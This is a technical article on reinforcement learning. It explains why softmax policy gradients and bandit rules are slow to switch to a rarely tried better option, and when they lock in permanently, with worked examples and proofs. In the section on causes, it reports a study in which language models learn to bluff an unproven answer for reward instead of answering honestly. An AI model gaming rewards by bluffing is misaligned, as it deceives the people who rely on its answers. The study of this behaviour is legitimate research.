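# Why a learned policy resists replacement by a slightly better, rarely tried one

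## What it means for a learned policy to resist replacement

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring actions. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, point out that, unlike a system that learns from worked examples, the learner is never told which action would have served it best. It finds out about an action only by taking it. A habit that already earns good rewards therefore gets most of the trials, and a slightly better alternative can go almost untested for a long time.

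A learner repeatedly chooses between two options. It picks one, the incumbent, in 99% of rounds and the other, the challenger, in the remaining 1%. The incumbent succeeds 80% of the time and the challenger 85%. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, their average rewards differ by 0.05, which is called the gap and written Δ. The learner's policy is the rule by which it chooses, here the probabilities 99% and 1%. This kind of problem is called a bandit, after slot machines. The learner does not know the options' average rewards, and in each round it sees only the reward of the option it chose. In larger systems, the competing options are usually heuristics, which are learned habits of action that work in the situations where they earned reward.

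Over 1,000 rounds the incumbent brings in about 792 successes and the challenger eight or nine. Whether that imbalance matters depends on how the learner turns rewards into changes of policy, and one common method is the softmax policy gradient. It gives each option a score, the logit θ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the options. A 99-to-1 split corresponds to logits that lie about 4.6 apart. The method then moves the logits in the direction that raises average reward. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, write the average movement of a logit as the product π(a) × U(a), where U(a) is the option's advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward.

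In the example, the policy averages 0.8005, so the challenger's advantage is 0.0495 and its logit rises in proportion to 0.01 × 0.0495, or about 0.0005. If the learner chose the two options equally often, the same challenger, no better or worse than before, would have a smaller advantage (0.025), but its logit would rise in proportion to 0.5 × 0.025, or 0.0125, which is about 25 times as much.

The factor π(a) enters because the method learns on-policy, meaning only from actions that the current policy produced. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei contrasts this with imitation, in which a learner copies someone else's successful attempts. He grants that imitation is useful at the start, to get the success rate above zero.

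### Three causes that look alike

An observer sees only that the learned policy persists. At least three different causes can produce this, and discussions often conflate them.

One reason is undersampling. The challenger would earn more reward if tried, but the learner tries it too rarely for reward to reinforce it. Many current methods compare a small group of attempts at the same problem and favour those that beat the group's average. If the learner tries the challenger 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts don't include it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but a hammer becomes the better bet once the key has failed twice. When the original training games showed the hammer at that point in at most one in 232 decisions, none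 of 90 reinforcement-learning runs learned to switch. The hammer's small initial probability even fell by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

Misestimation is a different fault, in which the learner tries the challenger a few times, draws the wrong conclusion, and stops. If a learner estimates each option's success rate and always picks the highest, it might know the incumbent's 80% rate well but give the challenger only three trials. The chance of at least one failure in those trials is 39%, and a single failure puts the estimate at 67% or lower, so the learner returns to the incumbent for good. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the best action in this position as "starved of data", its superiority never discovered. Researchers call the resulting bias the hot stove effect. A plain policy-gradient learner cannot make this mistake because it stores logits and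 does not estimate what each option is worth.

The remaining cause is inexperience, where the learner's low opinion of the challenger is correct at the time. If the challenger succeeds only 76% of the time at first but would reach 85% after practice, every accurate early comparison favours the incumbent, and acting on that comparison prevents the practice. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, give the example of an organisation that learns which software to use while also becoming more skilled with whatever it uses. Good results with an inferior system leave it with too little experience of the superior one to make that system rewarding. They add that a large difference in potential tends to upset the status quo, so the risk of staying with the inferior option is greatest when the challenger is only slightly better. The risk also rises when the organisation learns quickly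 which procedure to choose, and falls when it quickly becomes skilled with the new one.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) varied whether practice could increase a language model's reward. Their models had to judge whether a statement follows from a set of logical rules. The answer "derivable" earned a fixed reward even without a proof. The answer "underivable", which was the honest one on the problems that mattered, earned a larger reward, but only if a program accepted the model's supporting work. At the start, the honest answer earned on average 95% as much as bluffing with "derivable". In four runs the program checked the work, so better work earned more. All four fell towards bluffing and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest. In four other runs, a lottery with the same average reward at the start replaced the check, so better work earned nothing extra, and all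 four collapsed into bluffing. Because the starting rewards were equal, the difference must come from whether practice increased the reward. Practice does not always increase it soon enough. On a harder version, where the honest answer earned 92% as much as the bluff, none of three checked runs recovered within 160 training steps, though they ended at 20–47% honest, compared with almost zero under the lottery.

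Forced trials would distinguish the causes. The learner would have to use the challenger a few hundred times, whatever its policy prefers, with each result recorded. If the challenger succeeds 85% of the time from the start, inexperience is ruled out, and the remaining question is whether the learner held a false estimate beforehand (misestimation) or had collected too little reward from the challenger (undersampling). If the success rate starts at 76% and climbs, the learner needed practice with it. The causes often occur together. In Bottman and Oblomkov's runs, the bluff first crowded out the honest attempts because they earned less reward, which then left the checker with fewer and fewer attempts to improve.

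The standard bandit model does not account for inexperience. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that reward probabilities stay fixed over time, whereas in March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), performance depends on both an activity's potential and present competence at it. Results about bandits with fixed success rates therefore apply to undersampling and misestimation, but hardly to a rarely tried policy that improves with use.

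### Long delay and lock-in

The overtaking time is the amount of training until the learner chooses the challenger as often as the incumbent. In a delay, this time is finite, however long. In lock-in, the learner settles permanently on the worse option and never reaches that point. Delay and lock-in can look identical at any given point in training.

Softmax policy gradient can take extremely long to replace one policy with a slightly better one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting policies on a problem with three options, which give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the options start with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the learner is close to the best policy after 100 iterations. When the best option starts at 1% and the second-best at 5%, the learner first moves to the second-best option and needs more than 7,000 iterations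 to leave it. It does eventually leave, as theory guarantees for exact updates of this kind, but Mei and Osband stress that the guarantee allows waits that grow exponentially.

A shrinking probability is not proof of lock-in, because a better option can lose probability temporarily. If the running example gains a poor third option that succeeds 10% of the time and takes 5% of the rounds, with the incumbent at 94% and the challenger still at 1%, the policy's average falls to about 0.77. That is below the incumbent's 0.80, so the incumbent now has a positive advantage as well. Because the incumbent is far more probable, its logit rises about 38 times as fast as the challenger's, and the challenger's probability falls for now. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) analyzes a problem with a chain of successive states in which the best action's logit keeps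 dropping throughout an initial stage, which is also a delay and not lock-in.

A learner can lock in permanently only if its update rule allows it to stop gathering evidence. The linear reward-inaction rule does. When an option succeeds, its probability moves a set fraction of the way towards 1, and when it fails, nothing changes. In *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004) proved that if the fraction stays constant, the learner has a positive chance of settling permanently on the worse option, from any starting policy that is not already certain of the better one. If every update equalled its average, the learner would always end up on the better option. But each success of the incumbent shrinks the challenger's probability by the same proportion, and that probability can fall so fast that its sum over all future rounds is finite. The learner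 then eventually stops trying the challenger. This never happens if the fraction shrinks suitably over time.

The number of times the policy tries the challenger can help distinguish delay from lock-in. Under a delay it keeps growing, however slowly, but under this kind of lock-in it stops. A more practical test is to train for longer, over many runs, and see whether the share of runs that switch keeps rising or levels off below 100%. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did something close to this. At the rarity where no run had learned the hammer, they repeated the training with four and eight times the budget, and 15 of 20 runs learned it. They also continued runs that had failed in somewhat easier conditions, and 21 of 30 succeeded. Most of these runs had therefore only been delayed. A late switch rules out lock-in, but the five runs that had not switched even with the larger budgets could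 be locked in or could need more training. Establishing lock-in requires an argument about the update rule, such as the one Lamberton and colleagues give.

### Names for the effect

"Friction" is a convenient description of all this, not a standard technical term. The literature uses other names, which do not all mean the same thing.

In the theory of learning automata (simple devices that adjust their choice probabilities after each success or failure), the worse option is called a *trap*. Lamberton and colleagues call a rule *fallible* if it can end there and *infallible* if it cannot. These terms all describe lock-in. Policy-gradient researchers use the term *suboptimal corners* because a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one option sits in a corner of the space of possible policies. Mei and Osband use it for places that a learner leaves slowly. *An Alternate Policy Gradient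 Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) uses *sub-optimal policy saturation* for a policy that places high probability on inferior actions. Levitt and March's term for inexperience is *competency trap*.

*Path dependence* is the broadest of these terms and the easiest to misread. In economics, Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them, and shows that chance events can commit an economy to one that is not necessarily the most efficient. Arthur also calls this lock-in, but in a looser sense, meaning that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily change the path, not that it is permanent. The economic-history article *Path Dependence* describes the same process in railway gauges, where each railway gains from matching the others and small early differences grow. In machine learning,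 the Alignment Forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines the term as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. By that definition, training can be highly path-dependent without ever leaving a better option unused.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory gives rates and can prove that something never happens, which no finite experiment can do, but its proofs rest on assumptions that are often narrow. Mei and Osband prove that a modified policy gradient escapes corners quickly when every state and action has its own logit. They also give a counterexample in which the guarantee fails because several states share parameters, as they do in any neural network. Only experiments can test whether that failure is typical. In theirs, which trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, the modified method still recovered from bad starts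 faster than the ordinary one. Experiments with trained systems also let researchers set the challenger's starting probability and repeat the same training many times, but the environments are artificial and the models mostly small. Data from working organisations and deployed systems can show whether the effect does any harm in practice, but they are weakest at establishing cause. Levitt and March cite the standard typewriter keyboard as a familiar case of persistence, but nobody can rerun the history of typing with a different keyboard to see how much of the standard one's survival came from accumulated practice.

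## How long a rarely chosen better option takes to overtake

Chance makes it harder to analyze how long the switch takes, so the theory begins with a learner that uses exact gradients, which means that its logits move in every round by exactly the amount they would move on average. A few unlucky trials can't mislead this learner, but it can still take a very long time to switch to the better option.

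One unit of time here means one update at a learning rate of 1. The learning rate sets the size of each update, so at a rate of 0.1 the same change takes about ten times as many updates.

### Two options

Let x be the challenger's share of the choices, which leaves 1 − x for the incumbent. The policy's average reward then lies xΔ above the incumbent's. That gives the challenger an advantage of Δ(1 − x) and the incumbent an advantage of −Δx. Softmax policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the option's own probability:

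- the challenger's logit moves at the rate x × Δ(1 − x)
- the incumbent's logit moves at the rate (1 − x) × (−Δx)

These rates are equal and opposite, so the challenger's logit gains on the incumbent's at the rate 2Δx(1 − x). Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, has the same expression as the average part of a model that also includes noise. The last step turns logits back into probabilities. When the difference between two logits changes by a small amount, the softmax function changes the share x by x(1 − x) times that amount. Hence

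dx/dt = 2Δx²(1 − x)².

The share x affects the challenger's growth in two ways. The update rule multiplies its advantage by x, and the softmax curve is so flat at probabilities near zero that a given change in the logits barely changes the probability.

The challenger overtakes when x reaches one half. Adding up the time spent at every share between the starting value x₀ and one half gives the overtaking time:

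T = [1/x₀ − 1/(1 − x₀) + 2 ln((1 − x₀)/x₀)] / (2Δ).

In the running example, where the challenger starts at 1%, the bracket comes to about 108, of which the term 1/x₀ contributes 100. Dividing by 2 × 0.05 gives a wait of 1,082 units. The climb from 1% to 2% takes 514 units, the next doubling takes 265, and the one after that takes 140. After 500 units, nearly half the wait is over, but the challenger is still under 2%.

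Halving the gap doubles the time. The equation also stays the same if x and 1 − x are swapped, so going from 50% to 99% takes as long as going from 1% to 50%, another 1,082 units. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that this slow finish is general, since with exact softmax gradients the remaining shortfall in reward cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t.

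### The same options under a different algorithm

The natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not by how far it moves the logits. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that for a softmax policy this correction cancels the factor π(a), so each logit rises at a rate equal to its option's reward. The policy then follows the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a type's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. The paper describes ordinary softmax gradient dynamics as a "warped" version of this equation.

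With two options, the challenger's logit now gains on the incumbent's at the constant rate Δ, however rarely the learner tries the challenger. The share and the overtaking time become

dx/dt = Δx(1 − x),  T = ln((1 − x₀)/x₀) / Δ.

With a gap of 0.05, the two formulas give these overtaking times:

| Challenger's starting share | Softmax policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,082 | 92 |
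| 0.1% | 10,128 | 138 |
| 0.01% | 100,174 | 184 |

Both learners must close the same gap between the logits, which is 4.6 at a starting share of 1% and grows by 2.3 with each tenfold drop in that share. The natural gradient closes the gap at constant speed, so a challenger ten times rarer takes 46 more time units to overtake. With the softmax gradient, the rarer challenger also starts at a tenth of the speed, so the time grows with 1/x₀ rather than logarithmically. The delay therefore depends on the algorithm as well as on the options.

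Times within one row should be compared with care, because a unit of one method does not necessarily equal a unit of the other. Raising the softmax learner's rate about twelvefold would cut its time from 1,082 units to 92, matching the natural gradient. Even at that rate, it would need about 8,500 units from a start of 0.01%, compared with 184 for the natural gradient.

The natural gradient's short times also depend heavily on the assumption that the learner knows every option's average exactly. Suppose a learner makes one choice per unit of time. From a start of 0.01%, the natural gradient raises the challenger's share almost 150-fold in the first 100 units, but the expected number of times the learner tries the challenger in that period is only 0.3. A real learner could not have known by then which option was better. The softmax learner would have tried the challenger about 102 times before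 it overtook from a start of 0.01%, and about 56 times from a start of 1%. Lowering the starting share from 1% to 0.01% therefore less than doubles the number of tries before the switch, but makes the switch take more than 90 times as long.

### A bad third option

With two options and exact gradients, the better option's probability never falls. A third option that is worse than both can make it fall for a long time. The third option lowers the policy's average reward below the reward of the usual choice, and training then strengthens the usual choice faster than the better option because the usual choice is far more probable. Mei and Osband call this self-trapping.

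How common must the bad option be? Let the challenger have a small share x and the bad option a small share b, and write r₂ and r₃ for the average rewards of the incumbent and the bad option. The challenger's logit rises at a rate of about xΔ, and the incumbent's at about b(r₂ − r₃) − xΔ. The challenger gains ground only if its rate is the larger, which requires

x/b > (r₂ − r₃) / (2Δ).

The 2 appears because the challenger's good results raise both its own logit and the average against which the incumbent is compared.

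If the bad option succeeds 10% of the time, the threshold in the running example is 0.70/0.10 = 7, so a challenger at 1% loses ground whenever the bad option takes more than about 0.14% of the rounds. If the bad option starts at 5% and the incumbent at 94%, solving the equations shows that the challenger's share falls for nearly 6,000 units, to about 0.1%. The bad option's share falls faster, and the challenger starts to recover once its share is more than 7 times the bad option's. It catches the incumbent after about 22,300 units, about twenty times as long as without the third option. Under the natural gradient, it takes 91 units, because the difference between two options' logits depends only on the rewards of those two options.

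The same condition explains why the two starting policies in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* led to different results. The rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which makes the threshold ratio of best to worst 4. While the worst option still has 94% of the probability, both better options have large advantages, and the more common one gains faster. When the best option starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the best option's logit rises nearly six times as fast as the second-best's. When those shares are swapped, it rises less than a quarter as fast, and the second-best becomes the incumbent, with almost all the probability by the time the worst option has become rare. The best option's share then drops to about 0.4% before it starts to rise, and the escape takes more than 7,000 iterations at a learning rate of 0.4. Once the ratio of best to worst passes 4, it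 never falls back below that threshold.

Having more options can make the wait much longer. In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied softmax learners with three or more options, where the best option starts at a very small share x and the others keep fixed proportions. They proved that with K options, the time to get close to the best policy grows at least as fast as 1/x^(K−1). If the best option starts ten times rarer, it therefore takes about a hundred times as long with three options and about a thousand times as long with four. The 1/x₀ in the two-option formula fits the same pattern.

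The slowness remains even when the learner has full information about its options. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) used a coin-matching game in which the learner was told after every round what each of its actions would have earned. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Across games of increasing length, the softmax learner's regret (its total shortfall against the best single action) grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When the researchers added an action that always forfeited the round, the regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. Hedge, a standard algorithm that behaves like the replicator equation, kept its regret constant. After the opponent's switch, the softmax learner received feedback in every round that tails was now the winning choice, but its update rule scaled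 that feedback by the small probability it still assigned to tails.

### Problems with several steps

In the bandit examples, the best option starts out rare. In problems with a sequence of decisions, training can make the best action rare even when all actions begin equally likely. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* builds such a problem from a long chain of states with at most three actions in each.

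In a typical state of the chain, one action ends the episode with a reward of about one half. Another gives about the same reward and occasionally leads further down the chain. The best action gives no immediate reward but leads to the next link, and a learner that keeps choosing it collects a reward of nearly 1 at the end. Until the learner acts well in the later links, however, this action has the lowest expected return of the three under the current policy, so exact gradients correctly lower its logit. By the time the learner does act well there, it has almost stopped choosing the action, and undersampling then slows the action's recovery.

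Each link therefore waits for links nearer the end, and its own best action sinks for as long as the wait lasts. The paper proves that the time a link needs is at least on the order of the 1.5th power of the time needed two links earlier. If one link took 1,000 iterations, and ignoring constant factors, the next in the sequence would take about 32,000, the next 5.6 million and the one after that 13 billion. For the whole chain the number of iterations is at least

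(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ))),

where η is the learning rate, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the learner looks. That number appears in an exponent of an exponent, so the bound is even worse than exponential.

This is a worst case, with rewards tuned so that each link delays the others, and the theorem requires a γ above 0.96 and a very large number of states. It doesn't show that ordinary tasks behave this way, but it rules out a general guarantee that exact softmax gradients finish in a reasonable time, even from a uniform start. The natural gradient does have such a guarantee. The paper cites a bound proportional to 1/((1 − γ)²ε) iterations to come within ε of the best possible value, regardless of the number of states.

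### Why these waits are delays

All of these waits eventually end, so none is a case of lock-in. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that a bandit learner following exact softmax gradients converges to the best policy from any start that gives every option some probability. The best option's probability never falls to zero, and the policy eventually enters a region where that probability can only rise.

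The guarantee is much weaker about how long this takes. After t iterations, the shortfall in reward is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best option has at any point in training. If that probability is 1%, 1/c² is 10,000, but if a bad option first lowers it to 0.1%, 1/c² is a million.

For problems with several states, the proof also requires that each state is sometimes the starting state. Without this condition, training may never reach some state, as in the paper's example. The gradient there is then zero, so a wrong action is never corrected. Random sampling, which exact gradients leave out, can also make a delay permanent.

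### Remedies and what they cost

An entropy bonus adds τ times the policy's entropy to the reward, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability and τ sets the strength of the bonus. With two options, the bonus adds τ times the distance between their logits to the gap that drives learning. In the running example with τ = 0.05, the gap for a challenger at 1% starts at 0.28 instead of 0.05, and the challenger overtakes after about 265 units instead of 1,082. The gap is still multiplied by the challenger's probability, so starting the challenger at 0.1% instead of 1% raises the time nearly sixfold, to about 1,540 units.

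With the bonus, the learner never fully adopts the better option. Its final policy is proportional to exp(r/τ), so here it chooses the challenger 73% of the time and the incumbent 27%. The bonus also rewards trying bad options, because it ignores how unsure the learner is about each one. A smaller τ biases the final policy less but also does less to help the challenger overtake.

The learner could use the bonus to escape and then switch it off. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that this works, but its bound on how long the bonus must stay on grows with e^(1/τ), which is about 485 million for τ = 0.05. The two-option calculation suggests that the real time can be far shorter. The learner still has to decide when to switch the bonus off, and the bound depends on the gap, which the learner does not know. The paper has only partial results for a bonus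 that shrinks gradually.

The natural gradient removes the factor π(a) altogether, which becomes a drawback when the learner has to sample. A learner that sees one option's result at a time must divide that result by the option's probability to get the right update on average. In the softmax gradient, this division cancels against the factor π(a). *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that individual updates are more variable in the replicator-style update, where nothing cancels the division. The result of a single trial is multiplied by 100 for a challenger at 1%, and by 10,000 for one at 0.01%. This magnifies lucky and unlucky trials equally, so the learner may need much smaller steps. Morrill and colleagues propose a capped version that lies between the two methods.

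Wang and colleagues found that a learner can also escape faster by refreshing its data less often. In each stage, their learner draws attempts from its current policy, then takes many gradient steps on those attempts, weighted by reward, before drawing new ones. If it takes enough steps, the stage ends near the policy obtained by multiplying each option's old probability by its reward and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the running example, this update multiplies the challenger's odds against the incumbent by 0.85/0.80, or 1.0625, no matter how rare the challenger is or how many bad options there are. About 76 complete stages would take the challenger from 1% to parity.

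If the number of steps per stage is proportional to 1/x, the total grows only as (1/x) × ln(1/x), instead of 1/x^(K−1). But the learner would need some idea of x to choose that number, and long stages can slow learning early in training. The theorem gives the number of gradient steps, assuming exact averages, so it does not establish how many attempts a real system would need.

Other proposals change the softmax function. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) mentions one of these, the escort transform, as a response to both slow convergence, which it calls "damping", and sensitivity to the starting policy, which it calls the "gravity well".

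### A gate for rare successes

The modified gradient that Mei and Osband analyse keeps the softmax function and changes the weight of each update. Osband introduced it in *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026). The method multiplies an action's advantage by its surprisal, −ln π(a), which is large for rare actions. It passes the product, which Osband calls delight, through a gate that outputs a weight between 0 and 1. A rare action that beats the average gets a weight near 1 if its delight is large, a rare action that does badly gets a weight near 0, and a common action gets about one half. A temperature setting controls the gate's sharpness, and at zero temperature the gate discards every action with a negative advantage.

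In the running example with the bad third option, a temperature of 1 gives the challenger a weight of about 0.60, the incumbent 0.50 and the bad option 0.12, so the bad option does much less to make the incumbent look good. Both components of delight are necessary, because if the gate used the advantage alone, a bad option would keep the same weight however rare it became, and its influence would never become negligible next to the challenger's.

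For the zero-temperature version, Mei and Osband prove an upper bound on the escape time,

(4K / (Δε₀)) × ln(π₀(incumbent) / π₀(challenger)),

where K is the number of options, Δ is the gap between the best option and the incumbent, π₀ is the starting policy, and ε₀ is the share of choices that initially go to anything other than the incumbent. They describe it as logarithmic, and it is logarithmic in the ratio of the two starting probabilities. But ε₀ stands outside the logarithm. The theorem also requires the best option to have at least 1/K of ε₀, so when the challenger is very rare, ε₀ must be very small as well. The bound then grows roughly as (1/x) × ln(1/x), the same order as in Wang and colleagues' result. What the gate removes is the extra delay from bad options. With only two options there is none to remove, and the zero-temperature gate makes the challenger's progress very slightly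 slower.

The theorem also requires the incumbent to start close enough to 100%, but does not specify how close. It does not cover the start with shares of 1%, 94% and 5%, because the challenger would need at least 2%. The bound applies to the time until the challenger draws level or the policy leaves the region where the proof applies, whichever comes first.

The bound is also loose. For starting shares of 1%, 98% and 1%, it allows about 55,000 units, ten times the roughly 5,600 that the ordinary softmax gradient takes. Better evidence for a speed-up comes from Mei and Osband's simulations of three options with rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, which started with more than 90% on the second-best. As they reduced the gap from 0.5 to 0.01, the gated learner's escape time grew almost in proportion to 1/Δ, while the ordinary learner's grew faster. For the ordinary learner, a smaller gap both slows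 the climb and raises the ratio that the challenger has to reach before it can start climbing.

Mei and Osband also prove that the gated method eventually reaches the best policy, at least when each state-action pair has its own logit. Their proof for zero temperature uses a slightly different update. It multiplies the probability of each better-than-average option by an exponential of its advantage, which drops the factor π(a), much as the natural gradient does.

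The gate also has practical drawbacks. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) points out that the method is deliberately biased and does not estimate the ordinary gradient. The method is also sensitive to reward scale. Doubling every reward doubles every delight and makes the gate sharper, so advantages need to be of order one. In the running example, the challenger's advantage is at most 0.085, so its weight of 0.60 is barely above the incumbent's.

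## How chance can fix a learner on the worse option

A learner that follows exact gradients always leaves the worse option eventually, but one that tries a single option per round and sees one result can stay on the worse option forever. A run of successes with that option can make the learner so unlikely to choose the better one that it never tries it again.

Mathematicians have worked this out most fully for the linear reward-inaction rule, which came from mathematical psychology and learning automata engineering. According to Tarrès and Vandekerkhove (2012), in *On Ergodic Two-Armed Bandits*, the first proofs of when the rule finds the better option came thirty years after it was first published.

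Let x again be the challenger's share of the choices. When the chosen option succeeds, its probability moves a fraction γ, the step, of the way towards 1. A challenger success therefore raises x to x + γ(1 − x), an incumbent success lowers it to (1 − γ)x, and a failure leaves it unchanged.

With γ = 0.1 and a share of 1%, a challenger success raises the share to 10.9% and an incumbent success lowers it to 0.9%. The learner succeeds with the challenger in a fraction 0.85x of all rounds and with the incumbent in a fraction 0.80(1 − x), so the average change in x is

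γ × 0.85x(1 − x) − γ × 0.80(1 − x)x = γΔx(1 − x).

This average change is always positive and follows the same replicator equation as the natural gradient, slowed by the factor γ. A learner on the average path would therefore always come to favor the better option, after about 92/γ rounds. But Lamberton and colleagues point out that a learner could follow that path only if it already knew which option was better.

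### Why noise does not push the learner back out

In many random learning processes, noise keeps a learner from settling at a bad resting point by repeatedly moving it off the point, so that the average drift can carry it away. Under reward-inaction, the noise fades as the learner approaches the bad resting point at x = 0. Near that point, downward moves are tiny because each removes only a fraction of x, and upward moves are rare because they require a trial of the challenger. The variance of a single update is roughly 0.85γ²x near zero, so it vanishes along with x. Lamberton and colleagues call such a point a noiseless trap.

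While the learner tries only the incumbent, the challenger's share shrinks exponentially. Its sum over all future rounds averages x/(p_B γ), where x is the challenger's starting share and p_B is the incumbent's success rate. With x = 0.01, p_B = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the sum is 0.125. This is the expected number of times the learner would try the challenger in unlimited time, so in most runs it never does.

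For any constant step, Lamberton and colleagues prove that the probability of lock-in is at least

(1 − x)^(1/(p_B γ)),

where x is the challenger's starting share. The challenger's own success rate does not appear in this bound, which counts only the runs in which the learner never tries the challenger. A challenger that succeeded every time would still lose at least 88% of runs at γ = 0.1.

The true probability of lock-in is higher, because in other runs the learner tries the challenger a few times and then stops trying it. The last column below is a rough calculation that includes those runs.

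| Step γ | Average path overtakes after | Proven minimum chance of lock-in | Estimated chance of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 919 rounds | 88% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 9,190 rounds | 28% | 88% |
| 0.001 | 91,900 rounds | 0.0004% | 30% |

At γ = 0.1, the challenger's advantage hardly matters. Lamberton and colleagues show that if the two options were equally good, the learner's probability of ending up on the challenger would equal the challenger's starting share, here 1%. The challenger's advantage of five percentage points raises that probability only to about 2%.

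A smaller step makes the learner more reliable but slower. Lamberton and colleagues prove that the probability of lock-in goes to zero as the step γ does, but their upper bound on that probability is very cautious. In the running example, the bound drops to 1% only at a step of about 0.000003, where the average path takes 31 million rounds. The rough calculation suggests that a step of about 0.00027 would be enough, and the average path would then take about 340,000 rounds.

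### Steps that shrink over time

The learner can also start with large steps and reduce them, using a step of C/(C + n) in round n for some constant C. Lamberton and colleagues prove that this rule is infallible if C is at most 1/p_B and fallible if C is larger. In the running example, 1/p_B is 1.25.

The limit comes from how fast the challenger's share falls while the learner tries only the incumbent. With these steps, it falls in proportion to 1/n^(C p_B). If the exponent is above 1, the sum of the shares over all rounds is finite, and the learner may never try the challenger again. If the exponent is 1 or less, the sum is infinite and another trial is certain. With steps that shrink more slowly than 1/n, such as 1/√n, the learner can still get stuck on the worse option. p_B is unknown, but no success rate exceeds 100%, so C = 1, which gives the step 1/(n + 1), is always safe.

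Lamberton and colleagues connect this case to the Pólya urn, a classic probability model in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn of red and black balls, then returns it with another of the same colour. The proportion of black balls follows the reward-inaction rule exactly when there are two options that always succeed and the step shrinks as 1/n. If the urn starts with one black ball and 99 red ones, the early draws have a lasting effect on the proportion of black balls, which settles at a random level. That level is never zero, because each new ball is a smaller share of the total. A constant step is like adding ever larger batches, each 11% bigger than the last at γ = 0.1, so a streak of one colour can far outnumber all the balls before it.

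The urn also helps prove that the rule is infallible. When two options are equally good and the steps shrink suitably, neither option's share goes to zero. Improving one option can only raise its share in every round, so a better option's share cannot go to zero either. When one option is better, its share must eventually settle at either 0 or 1, so it settles at 1.

Tarrès and Vandekerkhove prove the guarantee for any fixed sequences of successes and failures whose running averages settle fast enough, so results need not be independent from one round to the next. The proof covers options whose performance drifts slowly around a stable level. It assumes that each option's results don't depend on the learner's choices, so it does not cover a challenger that improves with practice.

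Infallible steps can be too slow to be useful. In *How fast is the bandit?*, Lamberton and Pagès show that with the step 1/(n + 1), the incumbent's remaining share shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two success rates. With a gap of 0.05, halving that share takes about a million times as many rounds. A challenger that starts at 1% would need around 10^40 rounds to draw level on the average path. Lamberton and Pagès call this step the only reasonable choice when the success rates are unknown, but concede that it works poorly when the rates are close, which they consider the usual situation in practice.

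A larger C speeds up learning until the rule becomes fallible. In the running example, the rule is still infallible at C = 1.2, but the incumbent's share shrinks roughly as 1/n in some runs and only as 1/n^0.06 in others. This split occurs only when C is between about 1.18 and 1.25, and a learner would have to know both success rates to choose a value in that range.

### Using failures as well as successes

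Reward-inaction makes no update after a failure, although the incumbent fails in a fifth of its trials. Lamberton and Pagès proposed a penalised version in which an option that fails loses a fraction γₙρₙ of its probability to the other option, where ρₙ is a second sequence of small numbers. When the challenger's probability x is near 0, an incumbent success reduces it by only γₙx, but an incumbent failure increases it by about γₙρₙ however small x is, so the learner no longer gets stuck at x = 0.

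Gadat, Panloup and Saadane (2018), in *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms*, restate that this version is infallible if γₙ shrinks as 1/n^α and ρₙ as 1/n^β, with 0 < β ≤ α and α + β ≤ 1. These conditions don't involve the success rates, so the learner can meet them without knowing anything about its options. However, the penalties continue to apply to the challenger after it has won. When β < α and α + β < 1, the incumbent's share in the running example therefore stays near 3ρₙ and disappears only as fast as the penalties do.

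Gadat and colleagues measure performance by average regret, counted here in lost successes. A fallible rule's regret grows in proportion to time because some fraction of runs loses Δ successes per round forever. In the running example with γ = 0.01, the 28% of runs proven to lock in alone add 14,000 lost successes per million rounds to average regret.

The penalised rule's regret grows no faster than √n when γₙ and ρₙ are both proportional to 1/√n and the worse option's success rate stays a fixed distance below 100%. The rule penalises an option only after a failure, so it rarely penalises an incumbent that almost always succeeds. Gadat and colleagues therefore add an "over-penalised" rule, which sometimes applies the penalty after successes too, and prove that with well-chosen constants its regret is at most 31.1√(2n) for every pair of success rates. No method can achieve slower growth than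 √n in the worst case.

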